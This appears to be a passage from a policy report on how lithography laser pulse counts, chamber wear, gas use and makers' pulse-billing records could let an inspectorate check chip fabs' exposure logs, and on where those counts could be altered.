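### How long makers expect chambers to last

Public figures for chamber life have grown several-fold in two decades. Gigaphoton (2011) put the life of its GT63A chamber at 60 billion pulses (Bp), 1.5 times that of a conventional chamber. The company's paper *Next-generation ArF laser technologies for multiple-patterning immersion lithography supporting leading edge processes* gives a longer life of 70 Bp for the GT65A. Cymer (2017) extended its service interval from 30 to 40 Bp after testing the longer interval with Toshiba Memory. For KrF lasers, Gigaphoton extended the replacement interval from 15 Bp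 on the G40K to 20 Bp on the G41K.

| Date | Laser | Light | Chamber life (Bp) | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2001 | Gigaphoton G40A | ArF | More than 7 | Durability test |
| 2001 | Gigaphoton G40K | KrF | 15 | Product specification |
| After 2001 | Gigaphoton G41K | KrF | 20 | Product specification |
| About 2005 | Gigaphoton GT40A | ArF | More than 15 | Durability test |
| 2006 | Gigaphoton GT61A | ArF immersion | 20 (oscillator), 30 (amplifier) | Product specification |
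| Before 2011 | Gigaphoton GT62A | ArF immersion | 40 | Product specification |
| 2011 | Gigaphoton GT63A | ArF immersion | 60 | Product specification |
| Until 2017 | Cymer immersion lasers | ArF immersion | 30 | Service schedule |
| 2017 | Cymer immersion lasers with the new chamber | ArF immersion | 40 | Service schedule |
| 2018 | Gigaphoton GT65A | ArF immersion | 70 | Product specification |

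These figures for chamber life measure different things. A durability test shows that a chamber still worked after a given number of pulses, so its real limit was higher. A specification is the life that the maker is willing to advertise. A service schedule sets when technicians visit, and the date may depend on another part. Cymer's 40 Bp in 2017 therefore doesn't mean that its chambers lasted only two thirds as long as Gigaphoton's. An inspectorate would most like to know the maximum number of pulses a chamber could survive if the operator ignored the schedule, and none of these figures provides that.

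The stated chamber lifetime can vary even for one model. Gigaphoton has given both 70 and 80 billion pulses for the GT65A with improved electrodes, up from 60 billion.

Chamber life in pulses does not appear to be public for the lasers of 2025 and 2026. Recent announcements give percentages or periods of time. Cymer (2020) said its new chamber would let busy fabs run for about a year between scheduled services. If those fabs used pulses at the same rate as the fabs in Cymer's 2017 announcement, a year would come to 45 to 51 billion pulses. Gigaphoton extended a module's maintenance cycle by 30% on the GT66A, but did not specify whether the module was the chamber. *Contributing to sustainability delivers maximizing availability by the latest light source* (2023) reports a further 20% for replaceable parts on Gigaphoton's new ArF lasers. A 20% increase on 70 billion pulses would be 84 billion,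 but the starting point is not given. Gigaphoton's product page for the newer GT80A, *Evolutionary Immersion Lithography Lightsource Driving Lithography Performance*, lists a rate of 6,750 pulses a second but no chamber life.

KrF lasers have the same gap. Gigaphoton's *4 kHz KrF Excimer Laser Supporting 50 W Output* reports that the G45K's main modules last 20% longer than before. Gigaphoton describes the core modules of the G60K, in mass production since 2021, only as more durable.

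A laser's model number isn't enough to show how many pulses its chamber should last, because makers put newer chamber designs into old lasers. Cymer offered its 40-billion-pulse chamber for lasers already in fabs, and Gigaphoton's 60-billion-pulse technology also fitted the GT61A, whose oscillator chamber originally had a life of 20 billion pulses. An inspectorate that relied on the original specification could underestimate the chamber's life by a factor of three. It would need to know the version of each chamber as well as the model of the laser.

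### A ceiling from the number of chambers

Even without examining a chamber, an inspectorate could count how many a laser has used:

**Most pulses possible = chambers used in one position × longest possible chamber life**

Suppose the inspectorate first visits just after a technician has fitted a new amplifier chamber. By the next visit, the laser has used up that chamber and a second one, and a technician has just fitted a third. If neither used chamber could have lasted more than 40 Bp, the laser has fired at most 80 Bp, enough for 2.7 million immersion wafer passes.

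This is an upper limit, so it restricts how much an operator could have hidden but does not show that the operator hid anything. If the exposure log accounts for 50 Bp, the chambers could have fired up to 30 Bp more, enough for about a million undeclared wafer passes. To show that some of those passes took place, the inspectorate would need a lower limit. For example, if it could prove that each chamber had fired at least 35 Bp, the total would be at least 70 Bp, 20 Bp above the log. A delivery record cannot prove this, because the operator may have removed a chamber that had hardly fired.

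The table shows how much the total can change when the number of declared chambers stays at two.

| What happened | Pulses fired (Bp) | Immersion wafer passes |
|---|---|---|
| Both chambers replaced on schedule at 40 Bp | 80 | 2.7 million |
| Both replaced early, at 30 Bp | 60 | 2.0 million |
| Both replaced late, at 50 Bp | 100 | 3.4 million |
| Both replaced on schedule, plus one undeclared chamber | 120 | 4.1 million |

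Replacing a chamber before it wears out is ordinary practice. Cymer's service plan combines several replacements in one visit to reduce interruptions, which can mean removing a chamber early. A fab may also replace a chamber at the standard interval when it could have run longer.

**Late replacement** also happens. After upgrading more than 400 lasers to the longer-lasting chamber and optics, Cymer reported that most were exceeding their target service intervals. Those operators had no treaty to evade, and one trying to evade a treaty could run a chamber even longer by accepting weaker performance on less demanding layers. The early and late cases in the table differ by 40 Bp, about ten months of work for a busy immersion scanner.

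Refurbishment complicates the counting because a single housing can hold several sets of electrodes over time. Cymer's patent describes rebuilding a worn chamber with new electrodes, and in 2009 Cymer had a facility in Korea for refurbishing replacement parts. Gigaphoton calls its 60 Bp technology a "Recycled Chamber Operation System", which suggests that it reuses chambers too. The inspectorate would therefore have to count sets of electrodes instead of housings, which may be hard to do from service records. In the Gigaphoton application, "replacement" includes cleaning a part and reinstalling it, so an entry for a replaced chamber need not mean new electrodes.

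With two-chamber lasers, a different mistake is to count both types of chamber together. At the GT61A's stated lifetimes, 60 Bp would use up three oscillator chambers and two amplifier chambers. Multiplying all five by the longer life of 30 Bp would give 150 Bp, two and a half times the real figure. The inspectorate should calculate a ceiling for each position and use the lower one. If technicians replace both chambers together, though, they do so when the shorter-lived one is due, and remove the other with life left. Cymer reduced the difference in lifetimes in its XLR lasers by extending the oscillator chamber's life to match the amplifier's, at around 30 Bp.

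A future design might put both discharges in one chamber. IPqwery's *Cymer, LLC*, a list of the company's patent filings, includes an application published in February 2026 for a chamber with two pairs of electrodes, one for each discharge. With that design, delivery records would give only one upper limit on the pulse count, although an examiner could still measure the wear on both pairs.

The ceiling fails completely if the operator has a chamber that the inspectorate does not know about. The parts register that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose could help if it tracked individual chambers by serial number as well as tracking whole lasers. Inspectors could then also tell whether an operator had moved a worn chamber to another laser or fitted a fresh one just before an inspection.

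### Dating a returned chamber

A used chamber returned for refurbishment could set a minimum pulse count, which a delivery record cannot. An examiner would open the chamber, measure how much metal the electrodes had lost, and divide by the loss per billion pulses for that type of chamber. The estimate would not depend on any reading taken in the fab. The main difficulty would be establishing a reliable erosion rate.

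The erosion rate depends on more than the pulse count. Cymer's patent lists the laser's average duty cycle (the share of time it spends firing) alongside accumulated pulses as a way to predict erosion. The Gigaphoton application adds that heavy use may shorten a chamber's life, and that the load is high in memory production but may be low in logic production. AI processors are logic chips, so an examiner who applied the erosion rate from memory fabs to a fab that makes them might underestimate the pulse count.

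Electrodes may also erode unevenly. *Undercut Electrodes for a Gas Discharge Laser Chamber* (2023) proposes hollowing out the ends of the electrodes, or other places, so that they erode more uniformly. One measurement in the middle of an electrode might therefore not represent the rest, and the right places to measure would depend on the design.

The width of the gap between the electrodes can be an unreliable measure of wear. Cymer's patent mentions that a technician could observe the gap by eye, but in that patent and in *Method of and Apparatus for Extending Electrode Life in a Laser Chamber*, a motor can push one electrode forward as the metal wears away, which keeps the gap about the same throughout the chamber's life. The motor's position is also unreliable, because in both designs the controller can move the electrode according to the number of pulses, and the position would then partly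 reflect the pulse count it is supposed to check. The examiner would have to measure the remaining metal and compare it with a new electrode.

The laser makers are best placed to find out how accurately chamber wear indicates pulse count. They can compare the wear on returned chambers with the recorded counts, provided they have reason to trust those counts, and see how much wear differs between chambers with the same total. If it typically differed by 10%, to take a purely illustrative figure, an examiner could estimate the pulse count of a 40 Bp chamber to within about 4 Bp. That is 136,000 immersion wafer passes, or a month's work for a busy scanner.

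Random errors would partly cancel across a large fab. With 25 chambers of 40 Bp each, a random 10% error on each chamber becomes a 2% error on the total, or 20 Bp out of 1,000. Errors that push every estimate the same way, such as an erosion rate from the wrong kind of fab, would not cancel. An inspectorate could reduce these by calculating the erosion rate from chambers in the same fab whose counts it had monitored itself.

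Electrode wear could at best expose a large lie. If an operator said a scanner had been idle for a year but its chamber was heavily eroded, that would be strong evidence that the scanner had been used, as long as the inspectorate had recorded the chamber's condition at the start. A few thousand extra wafers would be undetectable because their effect on wear would be smaller than the error.

The evidence also takes longer to arrive when chambers last longer. A busy immersion laser fires about 4 Bp a month, so it would wear out a 15 Bp chamber in about four months and a 70 Bp chamber in about a year and a half. An inspectorate could ask for an earlier removal, but the operator would lose production each time. According to the Gigaphoton application, replacing a main part takes 3 to 10 hours, and the chamber takes the longest.

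### Laser gas as a weaker trace

A laser also consumes gas as it fires. The controller adds fluorine to replace what the discharges use up, swaps part of the mixture for fresh gas to keep impurities down, and occasionally replaces the whole fill. The Gigaphoton application suggests recording the amount of gas injected per pulse, which could help predict the life of a chamber. An inspectorate might use the same ratio to estimate the number of pulses from the amount of gas supplied.

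Full gas refills set another upper limit on the pulse count. On Cymer's lasers, the longest interval between them has grown from 100 million pulses, about a day's use in a busy fab, to 1 billion and then to the 2 billion that Nikon gives for the XLR 640ix. Those intervals are equivalent to about 3,400, 34,000 and 68,000 immersion wafer passes. Even the longest is much shorter than the life of a chamber, so refills seem to give a finer measure than chamber replacements.

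Software largely determines the interval between refills. Gigaphoton's 2011 gas control removed the need for routine full replacement, so on a laser with that system the number of refills would be weak evidence of how many pulses it had fired. Gas management uses time limits as well as pulse limits, so a laser can need fresh gas after firing very little. An operator might explain away extra gas use by claiming that the laser had been idle.

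Neon deliveries are no more dependable, although neon makes up over 96% of the laser gas. Gigaphoton first halved gas consumption with better control and then began recycling the gas. It recovered 85% of the gas in a trial with five KrF lasers on one recycling unit, and 92% in an internal test with a single ArF laser. It later announced a figure of up to 50% for neon in ArF lasers. A fab could cut its neon purchases by half or more while firing as many pulses as before. Where several lasers share a recycling unit, the purchases also don't show which laser used the gas.

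Fluorine use might follow the pulse count more closely, because the discharges consume fluorine and the controller has to replace it. A filter removes fluorine from the laser's waste gas, and Gigaphoton's G41K specification lists this filter for replacement after 100 cycles. If one cycle means one full gas change, used filters would give a rough count of refills. Gas-saving measures are still changing how much gas lasers use per pulse, and Gigaphoton's *Featuring advanced research at the premier conference on semiconductor technology* announced new work on reducing excimer gas use for February 2026. An inspectorate would therefore have to measure gas use per pulse for each laser, and again after every change to the gas system.

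## What laser makers learn through service and billing

A pulse count is most useful to an inspectorate if someone other than the operator already has a copy. Cymer has one for many of its lasers because it charges customers by the pulse.

### Paying by the pulse

Cymer introduced the OnPulse service contract in 2007. According to its filing for 2009, Cymer supplied replacement parts, on-site engineers and continuous monitoring of the laser under the contract, and the customer's costs varied with the number of pulses used. The price per pulse fell each year. Most of the revenue was for parts, so customers were in effect paying for wear as it happened instead of buying a new chamber when the old one failed.

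The accounting notes in the same filing contain the best evidence that pulse counts leave the fab. Cymer recognized OnPulse revenue each month based on the number of pulses customers had used on the lasers under contract, which required regular usage figures from fabs in several countries.

Laser Focus World (2008) reported that chipmakers had signed these contracts for more than 900 of Cymer's 3,300 installed lasers, or 27%. By the end of 2009 the number was over 1,200. Cymer (2010) reported adding another 146 in the third quarter of 2010, when it had about 3,500 lasers in the field.

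Cymer's revenue from contracts and service agreements rose from $48.8 million in 2007 to $122.1 million in 2009. Its sales of individual replacement parts fell from $197.5 million to $101.7 million over the same period, partly because of the recession. If nearly all the 2009 contract revenue came from OnPulse, that revenue averaged roughly $100,000 per laser. At that price, both sides have a reason to care about the pulse count, because Cymer loses money if it is too low and the customer overpays if it is too high.

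A fab with new scanners might receive no pulse invoices at first, even if it used the scanners heavily. Cymer's standard laser warranty typically lasted two years, and the company offered OnPulse when that warranty expired. Cymer would still have needed pulse counts in some cases, because the warranties on certain replacement parts were based on usage instead of time.

### Pulse use across all customers

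Cymer also tracked pulse use across its customers as a guide to its sales. Chief executive Bob Akins said that revenue from parts and service grew in the third quarter of 2010 because "pulse utilization remained high", the share of ArF pulses had increased and more lasers were in use. He expected pulse use to be high in the next quarter too.

Cymer must have had some way to track ArF and KrF pulses separately to make that statement. It may have had counts from every laser or estimated the trend from the lasers under OnPulse. The company published no pulse totals with the results.

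To check one fab, an inspectorate would need pulse counts for individual lasers, because a worldwide total would be of little use. If 3,500 lasers averaged 1 billion pulses (Bp) a month, ten busy immersion scanners running in secret at about 4 Bp a month each would add only about 1% to the total. That increase could easily pass for a normal change in demand.

### Billing since ASML took over

Pulse billing continued after ASML bought Cymer. In its 2025 annual report, ASML (2025) states that payment for OnPulse depends on the number of pulses counted from each light source, and that it invoices monthly. This is better evidence of separate counts for each laser than the 2009 filing, which mentions customers' pulses but not how many came from each laser.

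ASML, a listed company, records the revenue when it invoices customers, under an accounting rule for services whose price corresponds to the value delivered. Pulse counts therefore directly affect its accounts.

ASML typically charges a fixed price for a set period of service, and some customers pay for parts and labour as they need them. Neither arrangement requires a monthly pulse count. The number of lasers now under OnPulse does not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether the share has grown since 2010.

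The annual report covers 2025. There is no public sign that ASML stopped billing by the pulse in 2026, but its accounts for that year are not due until early 2027.

### Gigaphoton's service business

No public source appears to show that Gigaphoton bills by the pulse. Its service page describes preventive maintenance, a worldwide service network and a support product called REDeeM. Gigaphoton specifies chamber life in pulses, so its engineers need the count to plan replacements. An inspectorate could ask Gigaphoton for its maintenance records but might have no invoices or payments to compare them with.

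The company that services a laser may not be the one that made it. In 2006 Gigaphoton signed a contract with ASML on support for US chipmakers that used Gigaphoton lasers. Gigaphoton explained that lasers in the late 1990s had been too unstable and complicated for anyone but their maker to maintain, and that this had changed. If ASML's engineers serviced a Gigaphoton laser, ASML might hold the pulse readings. An inspectorate would have to find out who services each laser before asking for its pulse count.

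### How a count gets out of the fab

Neither Cymer's filing nor ASML's report explains how the monthly figure reaches the company. An engineer could read the counter during a visit, the laser could send the number over a network, or the operator could report it. The method matters to an inspectorate because it determines how often the counter is read and who handles the reading before the company receives it.

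Engineers' visits are the oldest way for laser makers to learn about a laser's use. *Laser device management system* (Sakanishi and Kurihara, 2001), a Gigaphoton patent application, describes maintenance workers who periodically travelled to the factory and replaced parts according to the number of shots. An engineer near the laser could also use a handheld terminal to request a log from its controller by radio.

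Scheduled service visits would be too infrequent for monthly billing, since a busy Cymer laser can now run for about a year between them. Someone would have to take extra readings, which would be easy at a large fab where Cymer's engineers are on site. These engineers are not the operator's staff, but the operator would control their access to the machine.

Sakanishi and Kurihara proposed a remote link to replace much of this travel. It works as follows:

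1. A set event occurs, such as a fixed number of pulses, a fixed period of time, an error or the end of a gas change.
2. The laser's controller collects data on its condition, including the number of pulses, and adds an identifier for the machine.
3. A computer on the fab's local network forwards the data to a server over a telephone line, a private circuit or the internet.
4. The server stores the data under the machine's identifier and compares them with preset limits, such as 80% of a part's expected life.
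5. A maintenance worker elsewhere sees the result and decides whether to act.

The server could be in a different country from the laser. It could plot the pulse count over time and warn when the slope became unusually steep or shallow. An inspectorate could use the same graph to see when a supposedly idle scanner had started running. The application describes a design, though, and is not evidence that Gigaphoton connected its customers' lasers this way.

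In 2008, Laser Focus World listed round-the-clock remote monitoring among the benefits of Cymer's OnPulse, and Cymer's filing for 2009 describes the monitoring as continuous and in real time. So some data must have left the immediate area of the laser, and probably the fab. Neither source specifies which readings Cymer received, how often they arrived or where it stored them.

A live link would give the maker a dated history that the operator could not later edit on its own computers. The operator could disconnect the link, but the laser's pulse count is cumulative, so the first reading after a week offline would still include that week's pulses, provided nobody had altered the counter. The maker would lose only the record of when the laser had fired during that week.

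Data can also stay inside the fab, on the laser or on a local server. The maker's engineers could read the records there without taking a copy. An inspectorate could do the same during a visit, but it would depend on the operator to preserve the records until then.

### The makers' data products

Both makers have sold software that measures much more than a monthly pulse count, mainly to help chipmakers find faults and improve yields. Public descriptions of the software are much clearer about what it measures than about where the data are stored.

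Cymer (2011) announced SmartPulse as a successor to OnPulse Plus, a data product it had introduced shortly before. SmartPulse gives chipmakers real-time data on the laser's behaviour for each wafer, so they can compare it with the quality of the printed pattern. An added instrument measures the shape and direction of the beam. SmartPulse was available only for ArF lasers.

Wafer-level records would be far more useful to an inspectorate than a monthly total, because they could show directly how many pulses went into each wafer. But Cymer designed SmartPulse for the chipmaker's use, and the announcement does not mention whether Cymer would keep a copy.

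Dorobantu, Thornes and colleagues (2019), in *Monitoring system for an optical lithography system*, describe a more ambitious Cymer system that can connect to the data interfaces of both the laser and the scanner, and to several such pairs at once. It stores readings over time, checks them against a set of rules and sends commands back to the laser. If the pulse energy drops unexpectedly, for example, the system can change the speed of the fan that circulates the gas.

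A single computer could then hold data from both machines, which would make comparison convenient, but anyone who controlled that computer could access both sets of data. Because the link can change the laser's settings, a chipmaker would have good reason to keep it off outside networks.

Gigaphoton's products have developed similarly. Photonics Media's *Laser Monitoring Software* (2015) reports the launch of REDeeM Cloud, web-based software that helps users analyse their lasers' performance together and reduce downtime. Despite the name, the data may not leave the fab, since a company can run web-based software on its own servers.

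A later platform, Fabscape, is open to outside developers. Gigaphoton offered them a free three-month trial to build their own dashboards and extensions or adapt existing code. An abstract in the SPIE Digital Library describes one extension that field service engineers can use to forecast a laser's performance and compare dates for maintenance. Engineers who use it must therefore have access to some of the laser's operating data, though perhaps only inside the fab.

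Because the platform is open, an inspectorate could commission an extension that exports only the laser's pulse total, the date and the machine identifier. The operator could inspect the code first to confirm that it doesn't collect any process data.

The patent document *Information Processing Device, Information Processing Method, and Semiconductor Manufacturing System* describes a computer that receives wafer identifiers, scan numbers and exposure times from the scanner and uses them to label each of the laser's records "exposure" or "non-exposure". These labels could supply the missing figure for the share of pulses that expose no wafer. They would be less helpful against a dishonest operator, because they depend on the scanner's data. If that data omitted an undeclared wafer, the wafer's pulses might be labeled "non-exposure".

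### A server with three levels of access

The Gigaphoton patent *Laser unit management system* deals most directly with who may see what. It divides a server into three regions and gives the laser's maker and its user, the chipmaker, different access rights:

| Region | Who can open it | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's | Laser maker only | Settings that control the laser's energy, spectrum and gas; total shot number |
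| User's | Chipmaker only | Wafer, scan and pulse numbers, linked to measurements of the laser light |
| Shared | Both | Measurements of the laser light and gas, error log, total shot number; no wafer or scan numbers |

In the description, the maker has the "first access authorization" and the user has the "second," so the maker cannot look up which wafers the pulses exposed.

The user's region can also hold far more detail than the shared region. The laser can write to the user's region at the end of every scan, with data for each pulse, which would mean 96 entries per wafer on the immersion scanner in the earlier example. The shared region would get only the entries made every million pulses or more.

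The total appears in both the shared region and the maker's region, so the maker would have a copy that the chipmaker could not open. However, the patent's rules cover access, and a separate copy does not prove that the total is accurate, because both copies come from the same laser controller.

The server would sit inside the laser or elsewhere in the fab, and a local or wide-area network would connect it to the maker's and chipmaker's terminals. The maker would need this connection as well as access rights to read the total from outside the fab. If the operator cut the connection, the maker would have only the entries it had already copied.

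Chipmakers would have more control over the wafer data. They could decide how long the laser temporarily stored these data and which items went into the user's region. They could therefore keep fewer wafer details without removing the total from the other regions.

The patent contrasts this design with an arrangement in which the maker reads the laser's control data directly and passes on what it is willing to disclose. The new design gives the chipmaker its own access to the shared measurements, while keeping wafer data from the maker and control settings from the chipmaker. This shows that Gigaphoton considered a pulse total suitable for both parties to see, though the patent, like the others, only describes a design.

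### What a maker could hand over

An inspectorate can calculate how many pulses a laser fired in a given month from little more than its serial number, two dated readings of its total pulse count and a record of any controller change. None of this information reveals a circuit pattern, a dose or a laser setting.

The total pulse count is still sensitive because it reveals how busy a scanner has been. Competitors could use it to estimate a fab's output, and customers could use evidence of idle machines to negotiate lower prices. More detailed data would be more useful to the inspectorate but would also expose more of the operator's process.

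| Data | Use to an inspectorate | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly total for each laser | Compare pulses with the exposure log | How busy each scanner was |
| Daily total for each laser | Find the days when undeclared work took place | Stoppages and changes in demand |
| Dates of chamber replacements | Check the count against wear | Maintenance problems |
| Number of non-wafer pulses | Convert pulses to wafers more accurately | How often the operator recalibrates |
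| Start and end of each burst | Count fields and wafers | Field layout and time spent on each exposure |
| Pulse energies and spectral settings | Check the calculation for particular layers | Parts of the exposure recipe |
| Wafer and scan numbers | Compare individual entries with the log | A detailed production history |

*Laser unit management system* describes how a controller can identify scans and wafers from the timing of the scanner's trigger signals alone, although adjustment firing can cause mistakes. In one example, the controller treats a pause of at least 0.1 seconds as the boundary between scans. That threshold would have to be shorter for the immersion scanner described earlier, where pauses average less than 0.09 seconds even with wafer changes included.

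Someone with the burst times could also work out how many pulses each field received and distinguish a layer with 615 pulses per field from one with 308. The difference might show where the chipmaker used a higher dose. Monthly or daily totals combine many layers and hide most of these differences.

The maker could protect the operator further by reporting one total for the whole fab, but that would weaken the check. In a fab with 40 busy immersion lasers, the monthly total would be around 160 Bp. A scanner that the operator had declared idle could add 4 Bp, or 2.5%, which is well within the uncertainty of converting pulses to wafers. A separate count for that laser would make the 4 Bp obvious.

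The maker could also make the comparison itself. For each laser, the inspectorate would send it the number of pulses expected from the exposure log and an agreed margin. The maker would report only the lasers whose actual count fell outside that margin. The inspectorate would not learn the other totals, but it would have to trust the maker's answer or audit a sample.

The least demanding role for the maker would be to confirm documents the operator supplied. An operator with an OnPulse contract could hand over its monthly invoices with the prices blacked out, and ASML could confirm the pulse counts. This would work only for lasers billed by the pulse, and only if the invoices list each laser separately.

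### What contracts and secrecy law might forbid

The terms of OnPulse contracts do not appear to be public, but they probably limit what Cymer may do with its customers' data, since chipmakers closely guard production information. A clause that allows Cymer to use pulse counts for billing and maintenance would not necessarily allow it to give them to an inspectorate.

Trade-secret law could be another obstacle. It generally protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A laser's monthly pulse total might qualify because it reveals how much the fab is producing. Trade-secret law usually makes exceptions for disclosures that are legally required, so the laser maker would be much safer reporting under a statutory duty than under a voluntary arrangement.

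The EU's Data Act, adopted in 2023, may also matter. It generally allows companies that hold non-personal data from connected products to pass it to third parties only to fulfil their contract with the user, but users can ask for their data to go to a third party of their choice. For a fab in the EU, the operator's consent might therefore be the simplest legal way to share the data, and an agreement could require operators to consent.

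China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires government approval before anyone provides data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body. That requirement might not apply to an international inspectorate, but a laser maker with records on a server in a Chinese fab would be unlikely to risk sharing them without approval.

The maker, the server and the fab may all be in different countries. Governments that wanted to use the counts would have to write the reporting duty into both their agreement and national law, protect compliant makers from customers' claims, and restrict what inspectors could do with the figures.

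## Whether the count is independent of the scanner's log

An operator could delete a night's work from an exposure log with a few edits. The pulse count is useful only if those edits leave it unchanged and the operator cannot easily change it too. "Independent" could mean four different things here:

- **A separate measurement.** The laser detects its own pulses instead of copying a figure from the scanner.
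- **Separate equipment.** The laser keeps its count on hardware and software that the scanner cannot rewrite.
- **A separate company.** Different companies stand behind the two machines, so no single company has access to both records.
- **Separate control.** Nobody with a reason to cheat, whether the operator or the government behind it, can change the count.

The pulse count is strongest as a measurement and weakest on control.

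### A separate measurement

The laser fires on the scanner's command, but its count does not depend on what the scanner later records. If the operator removes a wafer's entry from the log, the laser has still received the triggers for that wafer, so even a counter that only counts triggers would give an inspectorate information missing from the log.

A count of detected pulses would be better evidence. *Laser unit management system* describes a light sensor whose energy readings also control the laser's voltage, so a false reading would make later pulses too strong or too weak and spoil the dose. Someone could change the total in the controller's memory without affecting any wafers, so an inspectorate should trust the sensor's signal more than the stored total.

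The laser in the patent also measures its own electricity consumption, which should be higher on days when it fires more pulses. If an operator changed only the pulse total, it would no longer be consistent with the electricity record. Chamber wear could also reveal a large change to the total, though only roughly and much later.

The wafer and scan numbers in the laser's records, however, come from the scanner, so the two machines' records may agree on wafer numbers only because the scanner supplied both. If the scanner sent no number for an undeclared wafer, or the wrong one, the laser would store that error alongside accurate readings.

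The older method, which infers these numbers from the timing of the triggers, is less accurate but relies on triggers the scanner actually sent. It is therefore better for checking a log than using numbers the scanner supplies. An inspectorate that wants wafer counts from the laser should ask for the trigger times and group them by wafer itself.

### Separate equipment

The laser has a main controller and separate controllers for energy, spectrum, gas and beam measurement. The scanner has its own controller and sends triggers, targets for pulse energy and wavelength, and the wafer and scan numbers to the laser over signal lines. None of these signals would reset a pulse total, so ordinary editing of the scanner's log should not change the totals stored in the laser.

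The laser's pulse count is less independent of the scanner's log once the records leave the machines. The laser's data server may be on a network that the operator runs, and a system like Cymer's can put data from the laser and the scanner on one computer. An inspectorate should therefore compare the pulse count on the server with the one in the laser's own memory.

Another weak point is that the chipmaker controls how long the laser keeps wafer data. The design therefore gives it some access to the laser's data system for ordinary reasons, though this does not mean the chipmaker could change the pulse count. The access rules protect each side's secrets, but they do not protect the record from a chipmaker who wants to falsify it.

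### A separate company

The most obvious objection is that ASML owns Cymer, so when an ASML scanner uses a Cymer laser, both machines come from the same corporate group. ASML completed the purchase in late May 2013, according to *ASML customers ‘intensify’ EUV development* (2013), a report by the trade site optics.org.

Shortly before its acquisition of Cymer closed, ASML (2013) promised to manage Cymer as an independent unit for commercial hardware sales and service, and to keep supplying light sources to every scanner maker on fair terms. MLex's *KFTC issues remedies in ASML's acquisition of Cymer* (2013) reports that South Korea's competition regulator went further, requiring separate sales units and a firewall against the exchange of classified information. These conditions protect competitors and customers, and might also help keep laser data away from ASML's scanner business. But neither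 announcement includes a commitment to separate service records, and ASML now reports the revenue from pulse billing in its own accounts.

Gigaphoton also belongs to a larger company, Komatsu, which mainly makes construction and mining machinery. Gigaphoton began in 2000 as a joint venture between Komatsu and Ushio, and Komatsu has owned all of it since 2011, according to Takahisa (高久, 2025), in *サステナブルなギガフォトンのビジネスモデル*, a Gigaphoton executive's presentation on its business model. Komatsu's *有価証券報告書* (2026), its annual securities report filed in June 2026, still lists Gigaphoton as a wholly owned subsidiary, and Gigaphoton's *Company Profile* names Komatsu as the only stockholder. The securities report lists lasers for lithography but no scanners.

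The table shows how the main pairings differ.

| Scanner | Laser | Owners | Home countries | Evidence of the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Cymer | ASML owns both makers | Netherlands and United States | Cymer's filing for 2012 |
| ASML | Gigaphoton | Separate | Netherlands and Japan | Gigaphoton's 2020 announcement that ASML had certified its GT66A laser for the NXT:2050i |
| Nikon or Canon | Cymer | Separate, but Cymer's owner competes with both scanner makers | Japan and United States, with a Dutch parent | Cymer's filing for 2012 |
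| Nikon or Canon | Gigaphoton | Separate | Japan for both | Takahisa's list of the scanner makers that Gigaphoton supplies |

The pairing with a shared parent, a Cymer laser in an ASML scanner, was also very common when ASML took over Cymer. *ASML-Cymer merger imminent after Korean approval* (2013) cites the Korean regulator's figures for 2011, in which Cymer had 72% of the market for DUV light sources and Gigaphoton had 28%. Most of Cymer's units went into ASML scanners.

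ASML's ownership of both the scanner and laser businesses matters less than it may seem, because the chipmaker is the likeliest to cheat. ASML builds the scanner, but the chipmaker keeps the log and gives it to inspectors. ASML would gain nothing from a false log, and if the chipmaker pays by the pulse, ASML would lose money if the chipmaker also lowered the count. However, a government could gain access to both records by pressuring ASML alone, or one set of service accounts could open both machines. An inspectorate could reduce these risks by getting the log from the chipmaker and the count from the laser business, and by ensuring that no ASML employee can edit both.

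Unrelated companies can still be under the same government. If a Japanese chipmaker used Nikon scanners and Gigaphoton lasers, for example, all three companies would be Japanese. For an agreement between states, that could be a bigger problem than a shared parent company.

### Separate control

In every pairing in the table, the operator houses and powers the laser, decides who may approach it, and can disconnect the network it uses to send data.

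The laser maker's engineers do not work for the operator, but they are often subject to the same government as the fab. Gigaphoton lists offices in eleven Chinese cities and a training centre in a twelfth. Semiconductor Digest reports that Gigaphoton China is a subsidiary of Komatsu China, and that a Komatsu company in Shanghai previously did the service work. Gigaphoton China's staff therefore work for a company incorporated in China, and the Chinese government could order them to cooperate or keep quiet. Cymer had its own service offices in China, Japan, Taiwan and elsewhere in 2012, so the same issue applies to its engineers.

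The operator could not alter a count once it had reached the maker's headquarters abroad, but the state under inspection might object that the maker answers to another government. A Chinese fab accused on the basis of an ASML or Gigaphoton figure could claim that the maker had inflated it under pressure from Washington, The Hague or Tokyo. The securities report of Komatsu, Gigaphoton's parent, also lists ammunition and armoured vehicles among its products, which could make Gigaphoton look less neutral. Both sides would need a way to check the reading. For example, the operator and an inspector could read the laser together and sign the result.

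### Where someone could alter the count

Between the discharge and the maker's billing system, the count may pass through the laser's controller, a local server, a network and sometimes a person who writes it down by hand. It could be changed along this path in a few broad ways.

Physical access is the most basic threat to the count's independence. The operator's staff can be near the laser at any hour, and technicians regularly open it to replace parts. If the counter has no seal, an inspector cannot tell whether anyone has interfered with it.

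Replaced parts are harder to judge because most replacements are legitimate, and a real controller fault looks much like a faked one. The inspectorate would therefore want a reading at each changeover, both serial numbers and the old unit itself. It would also need to confirm which laser serves which scanner, because ASML has promised that its scanners will work with light sources from all makers, and even an accurate count from the wrong laser couldn't be used to check the scanner's log.

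Interrupted reporting is less serious than an altered count, because if the total is unaltered, the next reading will include the pulses fired during the gap. Network faults and maintenance also cause gaps, so treating every gap as a violation would be unworkable. It would be more sensible to require an inspection after any gap longer than a set limit, and to watch for fabs with unusually frequent gaps.

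The count's independence depends heavily on how it reaches the maker. A figure that the operator types into a monthly form is barely independent. A reading by a visiting engineer is better, but the engineer sees only the number on the laser. Frequent automatic reports leave less time for changes between readings, but they would still transmit a total that someone had altered at the source.

### What billing protects

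A reasonable reply to these worries is that laser makers have for years relied on pulse counts for income, so they have a strong reason to keep customers from tampering with the counts.

The reply applies to both laser makers. Gigaphoton's service page does not mention pulse billing, but Takahisa describes "pulse contracts" under which chipmakers pay Gigaphoton directly for the amount of light they use. The price includes replacement parts, and Gigaphoton guarantees the laser's availability. If a customer under-reported its pulses, Gigaphoton would keep supplying parts for work it had not charged for. Technicians also send worn modules back to Gigaphoton for repair and reuse, so it can see their condition. Gigaphoton would presumably notice if a customer's chambers kept wearing out after unusually few billed pulses.

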